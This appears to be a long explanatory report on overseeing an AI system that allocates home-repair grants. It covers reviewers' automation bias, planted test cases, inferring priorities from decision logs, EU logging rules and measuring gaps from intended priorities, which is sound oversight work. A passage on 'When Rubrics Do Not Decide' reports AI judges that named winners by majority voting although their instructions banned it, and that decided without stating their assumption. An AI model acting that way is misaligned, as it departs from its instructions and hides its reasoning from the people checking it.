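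People who supervise AI agents also miss errors, often while feeling confident. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a fault that the automatic checks didn't detect. The instructions had warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such faults. In 79% of the tasks where they didn't fix the fault, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking caseworkers how sure they are would therefore be a poor way to choose which of their decisions need another look.

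Reviewers may do better when they care about the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four had experts do tasks that matched their own work, while many of the other studies used paid online workers with no stake in the answer. But the trials with physicians and radiologists show that expertise doesn't guarantee careful review.

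### Missing errors because they are rare

Reviewers may also miss more errors when there are fewer to find. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searching for a visual target missed 7% of targets when half the trials contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. This *low-prevalence effect* matters in practice because targets turn up in well under 1% of cancer screenings and airport baggage checks, as Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) point out in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*.

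In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that were present 10% or 50% of the time, and attributed misses of the rarer targets mainly to lapses of attention. Reading a grant application is quite unlike looking for a shape on a screen, so these percentages don't apply to caseworkers. But there is another reason to expect a similar pattern, even among people who never get bored.

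*Counting the Bandages* works out how long a reviewer should spend on each file to keep the total cost in time as low as possible. Suppose an error takes κ minutes to find on average, and the chance of still missing it after V minutes is e^(−V/κ). Fixing an error now takes R minutes, and missing it costs c minutes later. If a share q of decisions is wrong, the best checking time is

V = κ ln(q / q₀), where q₀ = κ / (c − R)

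With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, q₀ is 0.85%. If 10% of decisions are wrong, the reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each file and will catch 92% of the errors. If 2% are wrong, the best time is about four minutes, and the catch rate falls to 58%. Either way, 0.85% of all decisions go out wrong. Making the system more accurate saves the reviewer time but doesn't reduce the errors that get through, unless its error rate falls below q₀, when checking is no longer worthwhile.

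The calculation also assumes that the reviewer knows the error rate. In the paper's experiment, an AI reviewer that was told a tenth of the true rate let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when told the true rate. Managers who tell caseworkers that the system is almost always right should therefore make sure that its error rate is still low.

### Green's case against human oversight

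If reviewers miss many errors, a rule that requires human review can make a faulty system look safe. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for such review and argued that people mostly can't do what these policies expect. Police in London, for example, believed a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States regularly overruled risk scores, but often to jail people whom the scores recommended releasing before trial.

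Green also argues that ineffective oversight protects bad systems from criticism. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion and received a list of concerns about the tool. Green thinks the court should have examined whether the tool was good enough to use. Human oversight also shifts blame from the officials who chose the system to the front-line staff who approve its decisions. Green would instead require agencies to justify each system in writing, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval before using it.

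The best evidence that review can work comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide whether a report of abuse or neglect needs an investigation. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined what the workers did when a software fault made some of the scores wrong. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, workers sent almost 60% of cases for investigation if the correct score was higher, and around 30% if it was not. More than half of the underrated cases that they sent led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the rest, so the extra investigations seem to have been justified.

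The workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They needed a supervisor's approval to drop a case with the highest risk label, and they still sent 57% of the cases wrongly given that label for investigation, compared with 66% of all cases that had it. The "correct" score was what the same model would have produced with the right data, so the study shows that workers can notice the effects of faulty data, but it does not show that they can correct the model's own misjudgments.

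All five conditions were plausibly present in Allegheny County. The workers had the call and the underlying records, time to inspect them, experience from before the tool existed, and the power to overrule it. A child's safety also depended on their decision. De-Arteaga and colleagues couldn't test which of these conditions mattered, and they wonder whether staff who had never worked without the tool would do as well.

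Better design can help too. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians consulted ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three with planted errors. Half also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The ratings came from three AI models, so they would offer little protection against an error all three shared.

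None of this refutes Green's demand for evidence. It shows that some reviewers do catch errors, which an organisation can't assume about its own.

### Testing reviewers with known cases

Airports continually test their baggage screeners with threat image projection. Software adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs to the images of passengers' bags (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). US screeners who find less than a target share of these added images in a month may have to take remedial training, according to GAO's *Aviation Security*.

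Real errors are usually too rare for such a test. Jarmak points out that if a sample contains two real defects, missing one of them changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. The grant programme could insert its own test cases as follows:

1. Choose past applications for which better evidence than the file, such as a home visit, has established the right decision.
2. Change the identifying details. Attach a wrong decision to some of the applications and the right one to the others.
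3. Mix them into the caseworkers' normal queue so that nobody can tell which they are.
4. Count how many wrong decisions the caseworkers correct and how many right ones they spoil.
5. Stop the test decisions before any letter or payment goes out, and tell the caseworkers how they did.

Inserted cases can also make reviewers more alert, but perhaps only to similar errors. In one experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 32 students searched for a T or an O among similar letters. They found 68.0% of the targets in a normal session and 75.6% in a session with 50 extra trials that each contained a target. In another experiment, when all the extra trials contained the same letter, people got no better at finding the other one. Testing caseworkers only on boilers may therefore not make them any better at spotting frayed cables.

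The effect may also fade quickly. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they give some reason to spread test cases over the month.

The measured catch rate will be too high if the planted errors are easier to notice than real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that projected threats sometimes look unrealistic. The safest planted errors are copies of mistakes the system has actually made, including omissions.

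To measure automation bias, the programme can show the system's decision to a random half of the reviewers and hide it from the rest. If, in 100 cases the system is known to have got wrong, reviewers who don't see its decision judge 80 correctly and those who do judge 60 correctly, seeing the decision lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points. Another method is to record each reviewer's judgment before and after revealing the system's. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) did this with pathologists who estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25%. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of that threshold 67 times, correcting 29 mistakes but abandoning 38 correct judgments. Having people decide before they see the recommendation also reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), so the programme could make this its normal procedure for high-impact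 cases.

Time per case is useful mainly as a warning. If a file takes twenty minutes to judge properly and a caseworker usually closes it in two minutes, something is wrong. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, though some of the extra time probably went on repairs. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they dealt with the fault (62% against 43%), so software that measures activity by keystrokes could record careful reading as idleness.

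### What a 1% overturn rate means

Suppose caseworkers change 1% of the decisions they review. The system may be very accurate, or the caseworkers may be approving almost everything without reading it. The overturn rate depends on both:

overturn rate = q × c + (1 − q) × f

Here q is the share of decisions that are wrong, c is the share of wrong decisions that reviewers correct, and f is the share of right decisions that they change. If f is zero, very different values of q and c can produce the same 1%.

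| Per 1,000 reviewed decisions | Accurate system, attentive reviewers | Inaccurate system, inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 11 | 100 |
| Share corrected | 90% | 10% |
| Overturn rate | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong decisions that remain | 1 | 90 |
| Expected result on 50 inserted errors | 45 corrected | 5 corrected |

Fifty inserted errors are enough to distinguish reviewers who catch most errors from reviewers who miss most of them. If reviewers correct 45, the 95% interval for their catch rate is 79% to 96%. If they correct five, it is 4% to 21%. Dividing the overturn rate by the catch rate estimates the system's error rate. With an overturn rate of 1%, the estimate is about 1.1% in the first case and 10% in the second.

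The programme also needs inserted cases in which the system was right, because a reviewer who changed one decision in a hundred at random, without reading the files, would also have an overturn rate of 1%. A minimum overturn rate is a poor rule for the same reason. Green cites European and British guidance that treats a decision as fully automated if reviewers agree with the system too often. That may expose some rubber-stamping, but it counts against accurate systems, and reviewers can satisfy it by changing correct decisions.

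### When another reviewer makes matters worse

A conscientious reviewer can still do more harm than good if the system is accurate enough. Suppose again that caseworkers correct 70% of wrong decisions (c) and wrongly change 1% of right ones (f). When 4% of decisions are wrong, reviewing 1,000 corrects 28 and introduces about ten errors. When 1% are wrong, it corrects seven and introduces about ten. If all errors are equally harmful, review does more harm than good when the error rate is below f / (c + f), or about 1.4%.

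Two reviewers can also catch fewer errors than one if each relies on the other, which psychologists call *diffusion of responsibility*. Suppose a caseworker would catch 80% of errors alone. If she and a colleague both check less carefully, each may catch only 50%. If their misses are independent, they would catch 75% together, and the programme would pay for two reviews.

Becker and colleagues cite one study in which adding a second searcher reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which it didn't. These results don't show whether people tried less hard because they had a partner. People may also feel less responsible when they have little influence. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less connected to a drone crash than those who did. The programme can reduce the risk by having reviewers work blind, scoring each reviewer on inserted cases,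 and making one named person responsible for the final decision.

### When an AI reviewer is the better final check

People don't always improve on an AI system's answer. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 50 physicians in which access to an AI model did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than physicians working without it. In a 2026 trial that *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, AI improved physicians' performance, but physicians with AI were still not reliably better than AI alone.

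AI reviewers can also find errors that people have missed. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published AI papers, and people confirmed 263 of them. It also found 60% of 90 planted mistakes. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. Litvak didn't count false alarms, which matter a lot if the AI has the final say.

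The share of errors an AI reviewer catches depends heavily on the model. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the strongest systems found 57% to 73% of the subtlest planted errors, while some open-weight models found under 5% of even the most blatant ones. None of these figures compares AI with people on the same planted errors, so an organisation has to make that comparison itself.

The grant programme can do this by giving its AI reviewer and its caseworkers the same inserted cases. As before, the AI catches 80% of wrong decisions and flags 3% of right ones, while the caseworkers catch 70% and wrongly change 1%. In 1,000 ordinary cases, the AI would correct 32 decisions and wrongly change 29 if it had the final say. The caseworkers would correct 28 and wrongly change 10, so they are the better final check even though they catch fewer errors. At these rates, the AI does better only when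 more than about one in six decisions is wrong. If a new model flagged only 1% of right decisions and still caught 80% of wrong ones, it would do better than the caseworkers at any error rate.

For a fair comparison, the test cases should include both mistakes that the AI reviewer may share with the grant system and errors in the file that a caseworker could find by phoning the tenant.

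## Inferring a system's priorities from its logged decisions

To discover that the grant system keeps putting off urgent repairs in favour of cheap ones, someone has to infer from many of its choices which attributes guide them. Economists have long inferred shoppers' preferences from their choices in the same way.

### From choices to a ranking

In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed studying consumers through what they buy. If a shopper buys apples when she could have had pears for the same money, she has revealed a preference for apples. The inference works only if we know what she could have bought instead. If the shop had run out of pears, her purchase is no evidence of which she prefers.

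Suppose the grant system funds a boiler instead of a lock on Monday, a lock instead of a fence on Tuesday, and a fence instead of a boiler on Wednesday. If the three applications are the same each day, no ranking can explain all three choices, because the boiler would have to rank both above and below the fence. The *generalised axiom of revealed preference* rules out such loops, except among tied options. In 1967, Sydney Afriat proved that a shopper's purchases satisfy this axiom exactly when some utility function explains them, meaning that each option can be given a number so that the shopper always picks the highest-numbered option she can afford.

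The theorem is about behaviour. A lift that always goes to the nearest call makes perfectly consistent choices without wanting anything. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a US Federal Reserve staff paper, takes the view that AI models likewise want nothing in the human sense but behave as if they did.

A few consistent choices prove little, because a system that decided the three grant choices by tossing a coin would still avoid a loop 75% of the time. Over hundreds of choices, even a fairly steady system will probably produce a loop somewhere, so a strict pass-or-fail test is too harsh. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025) therefore measured how consistent each model's choices were and compared the result with the consistency of 1,000 sets of random choices.

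The test covered 39 models from 2024. Each model made 160 choices, each time from a different group of 100 sets of answers to five moral questions, such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings. Seven models passed, meaning their choices were more consistent than 95% of randomly generated sets of choices. About two would have passed by chance, so some models did have a real pattern, but most did not pass. Even those that passed may have been following a simpler habit than a moral code, such as always picking the set closest to the middle of the scale. Their estimated ideal answers were all near the middle, and a model with that habit would look very consistent. Seror also cautions that consistency doesn't prove that moral principles produced the answers.

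### What the log must contain

To infer priorities from real decisions, the programme needs to know what the system could have done each time and which system was deciding.

| Log entry | Example | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Case attributes | Roof beam: need 3, urgency 5, cost $4,000 | Nobody can relate choices to need, urgency or cost |
| Options available and rejected | $4,200 left; beam rejected in favour of four other repairs | The choice reveals no preference |
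| Decision | Beam postponed to next month | There is nothing to explain |
| Stated reason | "Helps more households" | Nobody can compare the explanation with the pattern |
| Model and prompt version | Model snapshot of 3 January, prompt 12 | The analysis mixes choices by different systems |
| Criteria version | Rules of 1 January | A change in the rules looks like a change in the system |
| Override | Caseworker funded the beam on 16 January | The caseworker's priorities look like the system's |

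The attributes should be those the system had when it made the decision. If a caseworker later raises the urgency score from 2 to 5, the log should keep both figures. Otherwise the system will seem to have given an emergency low priority, when the score it had was 2.

Recording the model version can be difficult because a supplier can change a model without changing its name. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) used a dated snapshot of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 because a model without a fixed date may change silently between questions. A programme that can't get a dated version from its supplier can at least run the same set of test applications through the system every week and look for sudden changes in its decisions.

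### What European law requires

*Article 12* of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and support monitoring by the provider and the organisation using the system. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the time of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified it. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* points out that the Act sets no format or specific fields for other systems.

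The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, which include deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. A system already in use by then is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If the grant programme were in the EU and counted as high-risk, it could therefore use its present system for more than three years without meeting the logging rules.

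Even then, it could comply without keeping enough to infer the system's priorities. Article 12 doesn't expressly require it to record the repairs that the system rejected, the reasons or the version of the criteria used. According to the European Commission's page on *Article 26*, organisations that use high-risk systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. A programme that deleted its logs after six months couldn't compare decisions made one January with those made the next.

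Technical standards may fill some of these gaps. According to VDE, a German engineering association, the draft European standard EN 18229-1 covers how to choose which events to log and what the organisation using the system needs for monitoring. In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that neither this draft nor the related international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, was final.

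A fuller log also reduces applicants' privacy somewhat. A grant application may reveal an illness, a debt or who sleeps in which room, and a leak of the log would expose these details for thousands of households. The programme can reduce the risk by replacing names with codes, storing the key elsewhere and recording an urgency score instead of the letter that explains it. It can also list rejected applications by number so that nobody's details appear in another applicant's entry. But nobody can check the urgency scores without the letters, so the programme should keep the letters at least until the time for appeals has passed.

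### Reading values from real conversations

Most AI systems don't choose from a fixed list of options. A chatbot asked for career advice could give any number of replies, so nobody can log all the ones it didn't give. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) examines what Anthropic could still learn from such conversations. It starts with a random sample of 700,000 Claude conversations from one week in February 2025 and keeps the 308,210 in which the replies depended substantially on judgment.

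Claude models then read the conversations and named the values that seemed to guide each reply. If a user complained that a job didn't suit them and Claude suggested reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency". To protect users, the models left out private information, and the researchers removed any label that appeared in only a few conversations. In a validation exercise, human reviewers found the labels accurate 98.8% of the time.

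The result was the list of 3,307 values that Zhang, Sleight and colleagues later used. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, professionalism in 22.9% and transparency in 17.4%. These percentages don't measure how Claude ranks the values. Claude may rarely mention child safety because few conversations involve children, and still put it above everything else when they do.

The comparisons between different kinds of conversation are more informative. "Healthy boundaries" came up unusually often in relationship advice, for example, and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. Huang and colleagues measured such associations with the adjusted residual:

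r = (O − E) / √(E × (1 − share of the value) × (1 − share of the task))

O is how often the value and the task occur together, and E is how often they would if they were unrelated. Suppose 3,000 of the grant system's 10,000 stated reasons mention cost, and 500 of the applications are for roofs. E is then 150. If 210 roof decisions mention cost, r is 60 / √(150 × 0.7 × 0.95), or 6.0. Huang and colleagues, who tested many pairs, treated values above 4.33 as significant. A programme could use r to choose which pairs to examine, although cost may come up more often for roofs because roofs are expensive.

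Claude models did the labelling, so they may also have been inclined to find qualities that Anthropic trains them to have, such as helpfulness. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a conversation never fully reveals the values behind it. They found that Claude stated its values most openly when it resisted or redirected a user, and it resisted strongly in only 3.0% of conversations. The grant decisions that reveal most about priorities are probably a minority too, because urgency and cost often favour the same repair.

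### A choice model for the grants

When the options are known, a *logistic choice model* can estimate how much each attribute counts. Suppose the log contains 400 occasions on which the system had money for only one of two repairs, A and B, for households in equal need. The programme ranks all applications by urgency and by cost and divides each ranking into fifths. The most urgent fifth scores 5 for urgency and the cheapest fifth scores 5 for low cost, so a step means roughly the same thing on both scales. The model is

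probability of funding A = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

d = w₁ × (urgency of A − urgency of B) + w₂ × (low cost of A − low cost of B)

If A and B have the same scores, d is zero and each has a 50% chance of being chosen. Maximum likelihood estimation finds the weights w₁ and w₂ that make the 400 logged choices most probable. Suppose the estimates are 0.6 for urgency and 0.9 for low cost.

If two repairs cost the same and one is a step more urgent, the system funds the more urgent one 65% of the time. If they are equally urgent and one is a step cheaper, it funds the cheaper one 71% of the time. The weight on cost is 0.9 and the weight on urgency is 0.6, so one step in cost counts as much as one and a half steps in urgency. A roof beam with the highest urgency and the highest cost would be chosen over a cheap gate that can wait only 23% of the time. If the values of repairs add up, the beam would have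 almost no chance against four cheap repairs together, which fits the system's tendency to postpone such beams.

The ratio of the weights is easier to interpret than their sizes, which also depend on how consistently the system follows its priorities. A system that often chooses against its priorities has smaller weights than one that rarely does. If an update halved both weights, cost would still count one and a half times as much as urgency, but the system's decisions would be less predictable.

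With 400 choices in which urgency and cost vary independently, the 95% margins are about ±0.16 for the urgency weight and ±0.19 for the cost weight. The ratio of the cost weight to the urgency weight could be anywhere from about 1.1 to 1.9, so we can conclude that low cost counts for more than urgency in these choices, but not exactly how much more.

The model also gives each step in urgency the same value, so it would not fit a system that treats the top level as an emergency and ignores the differences below it. The programme can check for this by estimating a separate value for each level.

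### When different priorities leave the same log

Now suppose that for a whole month, every urgent repair is also cheap. The urgent repairs are to frayed cables and broken locks, the expensive work is all fences and repainting, and each application has the same score for urgency as for low cost. The estimates can then give only the sum of the two weights, 1.5. The log would look the same whether the system gave weight to both, only to urgency, or only to low cost.

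| Priority | Weights for urgency and low cost | Chance of funding a repair one step more urgent and one step cheaper | One step more urgent, same cost | Same urgency, one step cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.6 and 0.9 | 82% | 65% | 71% |
| Urgency only | 1.5 and 0 | 82% | 82% | 50% |
| Low cost only | 0 and 1.5 | 82% | 50% | 82% |

Collecting more cases of the same kind won't help. Economists call this an *identification problem* because the data can't show which explanation is true. Real attributes are rarely perfectly correlated, but a strong correlation is nearly as bad. If the scores for urgency and low cost had a correlation of 0.95, the margin on each weight from 400 choices would be about ±0.45, too wide to tell which matters more.

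As the last two columns of the table suggest, the programme can solve this by writing pairs of test applications that differ in only one attribute and having the system choose between them. In one pair, both cables cost $60 to replace, but one has started to spark. In another, two equally dangerous beams cost $2,000 and $4,000. With 100 pairs of each kind, the margins of error are about nine percentage points, small enough to distinguish the three priorities in the table.

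It is hard to change only one thing between the two applications in a pair. If the price of a new lock rises from $60 to $2,000, the system may refuse because the request looks fraudulent, and the refusal will be weak evidence of how it weighs ordinary costs. A higher price can also suggest more serious damage. The programme should therefore keep prices within the usual range and ask a caseworker to check that each pair differs only as intended. It should also show every pair in both orders, in case the system tends to pick whichever application comes first.

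Another approach is to vary several attributes at once, independently of each other. Abdel Haq and colleagues used this to find out how people trade income against a longer life. Real careers are a poor guide, because dangerous jobs pay more but also differ from safe ones in many other ways. The researchers randomised income, age at death, hardship at work and other details in 28 written life stories, then paired the stories and asked readers which life they would prefer. Because income and age at death varied independently, the researchers could tell from the choices how much each one counted.

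About 2,900 Americans and GPT-5.4 judged the same pairs. For longer life and for hardship at work, the model's choices implied values within 50% of those implied by the Americans' choices. But the researchers were testing whether the model could reproduce human preferences, so the match is no evidence of what GPT-5.4 would prioritise when deciding grants.

### Fairness in a controlled game

Cook and colleagues used controlled choices to study the models' own behaviour. In their version of the dictator game, a model decides what share p of a pot of money to offer another player. If the other player refuses, the model keeps the whole pot, so a purely selfish player would offer nothing. They described the value of an offer as

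value = (1 − p) − α × max(1 − 2p, 0) − β × max(2p − 1, 0)

The first term is the share the model keeps, the second is a penalty for keeping more than half, and the third is a penalty for giving away more than half. If α is above 0.5, the best choice is an equal split. α and β were estimated with a logistic model like the one for the grants, in which better offers are more likely to be chosen but not certain to be.

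α was between about 1.5 and 3.7 for eight of the nine models with estimates, compared with about 0.42 in a review of experiments on people. Most models thus behaved as if they had a much stronger dislike of keeping the larger share than people do. Google's Gemma 3 offered nothing every time, so the researchers had no variation from which to estimate its α. The size of the pot made almost no difference, which Cook and colleagues regard as a sign of consistent preferences.

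The wording of the task made a large difference. Mistral Small 3.1 offered about 1% of the pot when advising a player and about 44% when it took that player's role. When the researchers presented the same problem as a currency trade, offers from two versions of Meta's Llama 4 fell to zero. Some models also recognised the game, and one explained its offer by citing research in which people commonly accept 40% to 50%. Cook and colleagues did not try to separate knowledge of the literature from a preference for fairness, so the high values of α may partly reflect that knowledge.

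A grant programme that wants to know how its system weighs cost should test it with grant applications and the prompt it uses every day, because a system that shares generously in a game may still postpone every application for an expensive roof.

### Whether a stable ranking exists

The choice model will produce weights even for a system with no stable priorities. If the system favours urgency in the morning and cost in the afternoon, the weights will be an average that doesn't describe its decisions at either time.

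Cook and colleagues found much less stability in a second task. Models played an unemployed worker who could either take a job permanently at a given daily wage or keep collecting benefits while waiting for a better offer. The lowest wage a model accepts implies a discount factor, which is how much a dollar tomorrow is worth today. The larger models usually had a clear cutoff, while the smallest accepted almost anything. But even when the choices had a consistent explanation, the average discount factor ranged from about 0.2 to 0.8 depending on the model and the wording. For most combinations of model and wording, it also varied from one set of wages and benefits to the next, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3. If patience were a fixed trait, changing the amounts shouldn't have affected it.

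A model can also reverse its preference when the question changes from choosing to pricing. In the early 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people often choose a gamble with a good chance of a small prize but put a higher price on one with a small chance of a large prize. An experiment on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro found the same pattern. Each model chose between two gambles and, in separate sessions, named a selling price for each. If a is the share of choices for the safer gamble and b is the chance that it gets the higher price, then

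inconsistency = a × (1 − b) + (1 − a) × b

This was 48.4% at the models' lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at their highest. Those figures include ordinary randomness, since a model that tossed a coin for both tasks would score 50%. The smallest disagreement compatible with the answers is the difference between a and b, which averaged 34.2% and 27.1% at the same settings. So randomness can't explain most of the inconsistency, and more reasoning reduced it only modestly. Most of the reversals were in the direction that Lichtenstein and Slovic had found in people. The models were seldom inconsistent when one gamble was plainly better than the other, so inconsistency seems to arise mainly when each option is better on a different attribute.

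The grant programme could easily have this problem. It might have the system score each application from 0 to 100 most of the time, but choose directly between two applications at the end of the day. If the system gives more weight to urgency when choosing and to cost when scoring, an urgent but expensive application could win the comparison and still get the lower score.

The answer format can also affect the inferred priorities. In another experiment, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between pairs of tasks, such as writing a poem or designing a water filter, and answered either in free text or on a fixed form. The format didn't affect whether they rated a task above or below doing nothing, but it sometimes substantially changed how strongly they favoured or avoided it. This was partly because models answering in free text often refused to choose between two tasks they rated below doing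 nothing. The rating for two tasks in sequence was only roughly the sum of their separate ratings, which is a reason to test choices between one beam and four small repairs directly.

These results don't rule out a stable ranking within one narrow job. The grant system answers the same kind of question in the same format thousands of times, while the experiments changed the format or the setting on purpose. Whether its ranking is stable is something the programme can check:

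1. Estimate the weights from 300 of the 400 choices and use them to predict the other 100. If the predictions are hardly better than guessing, the ranking explains little.
2. Estimate the weights separately for different kinds of repair and different weeks. Cost may decide between fences and hardly matter for boilers.
3. Repeat the paired test cases with reworded prompts, and with scores instead of direct choices.

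Suppose the ratio is 1.5 when the system chooses directly and 0.7 when it scores each application. The programme then has two sets of priorities to report, one for each format. It also has a fault to fix, because a family's chance of getting its roof repaired depends on which format the software uses.

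## Comparing observed priorities with intended ones

Judging from the log, the grant system gives urgency only two thirds as much weight as low cost. Suppose the managers wanted urgency to count twice as much as low cost. They can call the result a fault only because they stated their intention precisely enough to check it against the log. Almost any log would be consistent with an instruction such as "prioritise urgent repairs while controlling costs".

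### Stating the intention precisely

Managers can state an intention as a strict order, as weights, or as a limit that no trade-off may cross.

| Form | Intention | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict order | The more urgent repair comes first, and cost only breaks ties | The system funds a less urgent repair because it is cheaper |
| Weights | A step in urgency counts twice as much as a step in low cost | The estimated ratio is clearly above or below 2 |
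| Limit | No household goes without heating for more than two days in January | One household waits three days |

A strict order is simple, but it would put a very expensive repair ahead of any number of cheap ones that were only slightly less urgent. A large ratio of urgency weight to cost weight has the same effect when the system chooses between two repairs. On the programme's five-step scales, costs can differ by at most four steps, so once the ratio is above 4, one step in urgency outweighs any difference in cost.

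Limits are the easiest to check because software can search the whole log for breaches. They are needed as well as weights, since a system with exactly the right weights on average could still leave one family without heating.

If the criteria include no rule for resolving conflicts, the system has to supply one. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, call this "silent value completion" when the system doesn't declare the rule. They gave six AI judges pairs of answers already scored on five yes-or-no criteria and told them to name a winner only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. With no reasoning step, the judges still named a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts. Whenever a judge chose the same answer in both orders of presentation, that answer had won on more criteria, although the instructions banned majority voting. A grant system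 that decided this way would give a small saving the same weight as a serious danger.

Reasoning almost eliminated the problem when the rule was explicit, with two violations in 9,720 judgments. But it can't supply a rule that nobody has written. When the instructions left the trade-off open, GPT-6.1-sol named a winner without stating its assumption in 29.8% of 400 conflicts.

Managers who can't agree on one ratio can set a range. Pan and colleagues treat a choice as supported only if every permitted set of weights favours it. If R is the weight of urgency relative to low cost, the advantage of repair A over repair B is

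R × (urgency of A − urgency of B) + (low cost of A − low cost of B)

Suppose the managers allow any R from 1.5 to 3. If A is one step more urgent and two steps more expensive than B, its advantage is R − 2, which ranges from −0.5 to 1, so the system may fund either repair. If A is the failing beam and B is the cheap gate that can wait, A is four steps higher on both scales. Its advantage is then 4R − 4, which is positive for every allowed R, so funding the gate goes against the managers' intention.

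### Setting a tolerance and testing the gap

The managers can use the same range, 1.5 to 3, as the tolerance for the system's estimated ratio. They can check whether this range is reasonable by looking at the decisions it would permit. The system actually funds the beam over the gate 23% of the time. If it stayed as consistent as it is now (the two weights still adding up to 1.5), it would do so 77% of the time at a ratio of 1.5, 88% at 2 and 95% at 3.

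The programme then compares the tolerance with the 95% interval for the ratio:

1. If the whole interval is inside the tolerance, the system matches the intention on this measure.
2. If the whole interval is outside, the gap is too large for sampling error to explain.
3. If the interval crosses a limit of the tolerance, the programme needs more choices.

The 400 logged choices give a ratio of 0.67, with an interval of about 0.5 to 0.9. The whole interval is below 1.5, so the gap is not just sampling noise.

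Confirming a match takes more data than detecting a gap this large. If a system's true ratio is exactly 2, its interval will fit inside the tolerance only about one time in five with 400 choices, but nearly nine times in ten with 1,000. Reporting that the ratio "does not differ significantly from 2" can't replace this test, because almost any system would produce that result with few enough choices.

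Systems that weigh dozens of attributes need a summary measure. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, estimate an organisation's weights from its past decisions and a model's weights from its decisions on the same cases. They then calculate the cosine similarity:

similarity = Σ(organisation's weight × model's weight) / (length of organisation's weights × length of model's weights)

The length of a set of weights is the square root of the sum of their squares. A similarity of 1 means the weights are in the same proportions, and 0 means they are unrelated. On 1,000 European Court of Human Rights cases about the right to a fair trial, ten models' similarity to the court ranged from −0.21 to 0.84. Price and general benchmark scores did not predict which models were closest to the court.

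This measure can make a serious gap look small. The grant system's weights of 0.6 and 0.9 have a similarity of 0.87 to the intended weights of 2 and 1, even though they reverse the order of the two attributes. A programme with only a few attributes should publish the weights themselves.

### Tracking changes between versions

A new model version can widen or close the gap overnight, which the weekly test applications should reveal. Suppose these include 200 pairs in which one repair is more urgent and the other cheaper. The old version funds the more urgent repair in 70 pairs and the new one in 92. In 34 pairs the choice has moved to the urgent repair, and in 12 it has moved to the cheap one. McNemar's test compares the two kinds of change:

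z = (34 − 12) / √(34 + 12) = 3.2

If the versions had the same priorities, random changes would be about equally common in both directions, and z would be beyond ±2 only about 5% of the time. A programme that runs the test every week would still have two or three false alarms a year. With a threshold of ±3, it would have about one every seven years.

Comparing each version only with the previous one can miss slow drift. If urgency loses a little weight in each of ten updates, no single change may be large enough to notice. The programme should also compare every version with a fixed early one and with the intended ratio.

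### What exactly disagrees with what

People often use the word "gap" for quite different mismatches.

| Comparison | Example of a gap |
|---|---|
| What the system says and what it does | It explains that urgency came first but funds the cheaper repair |
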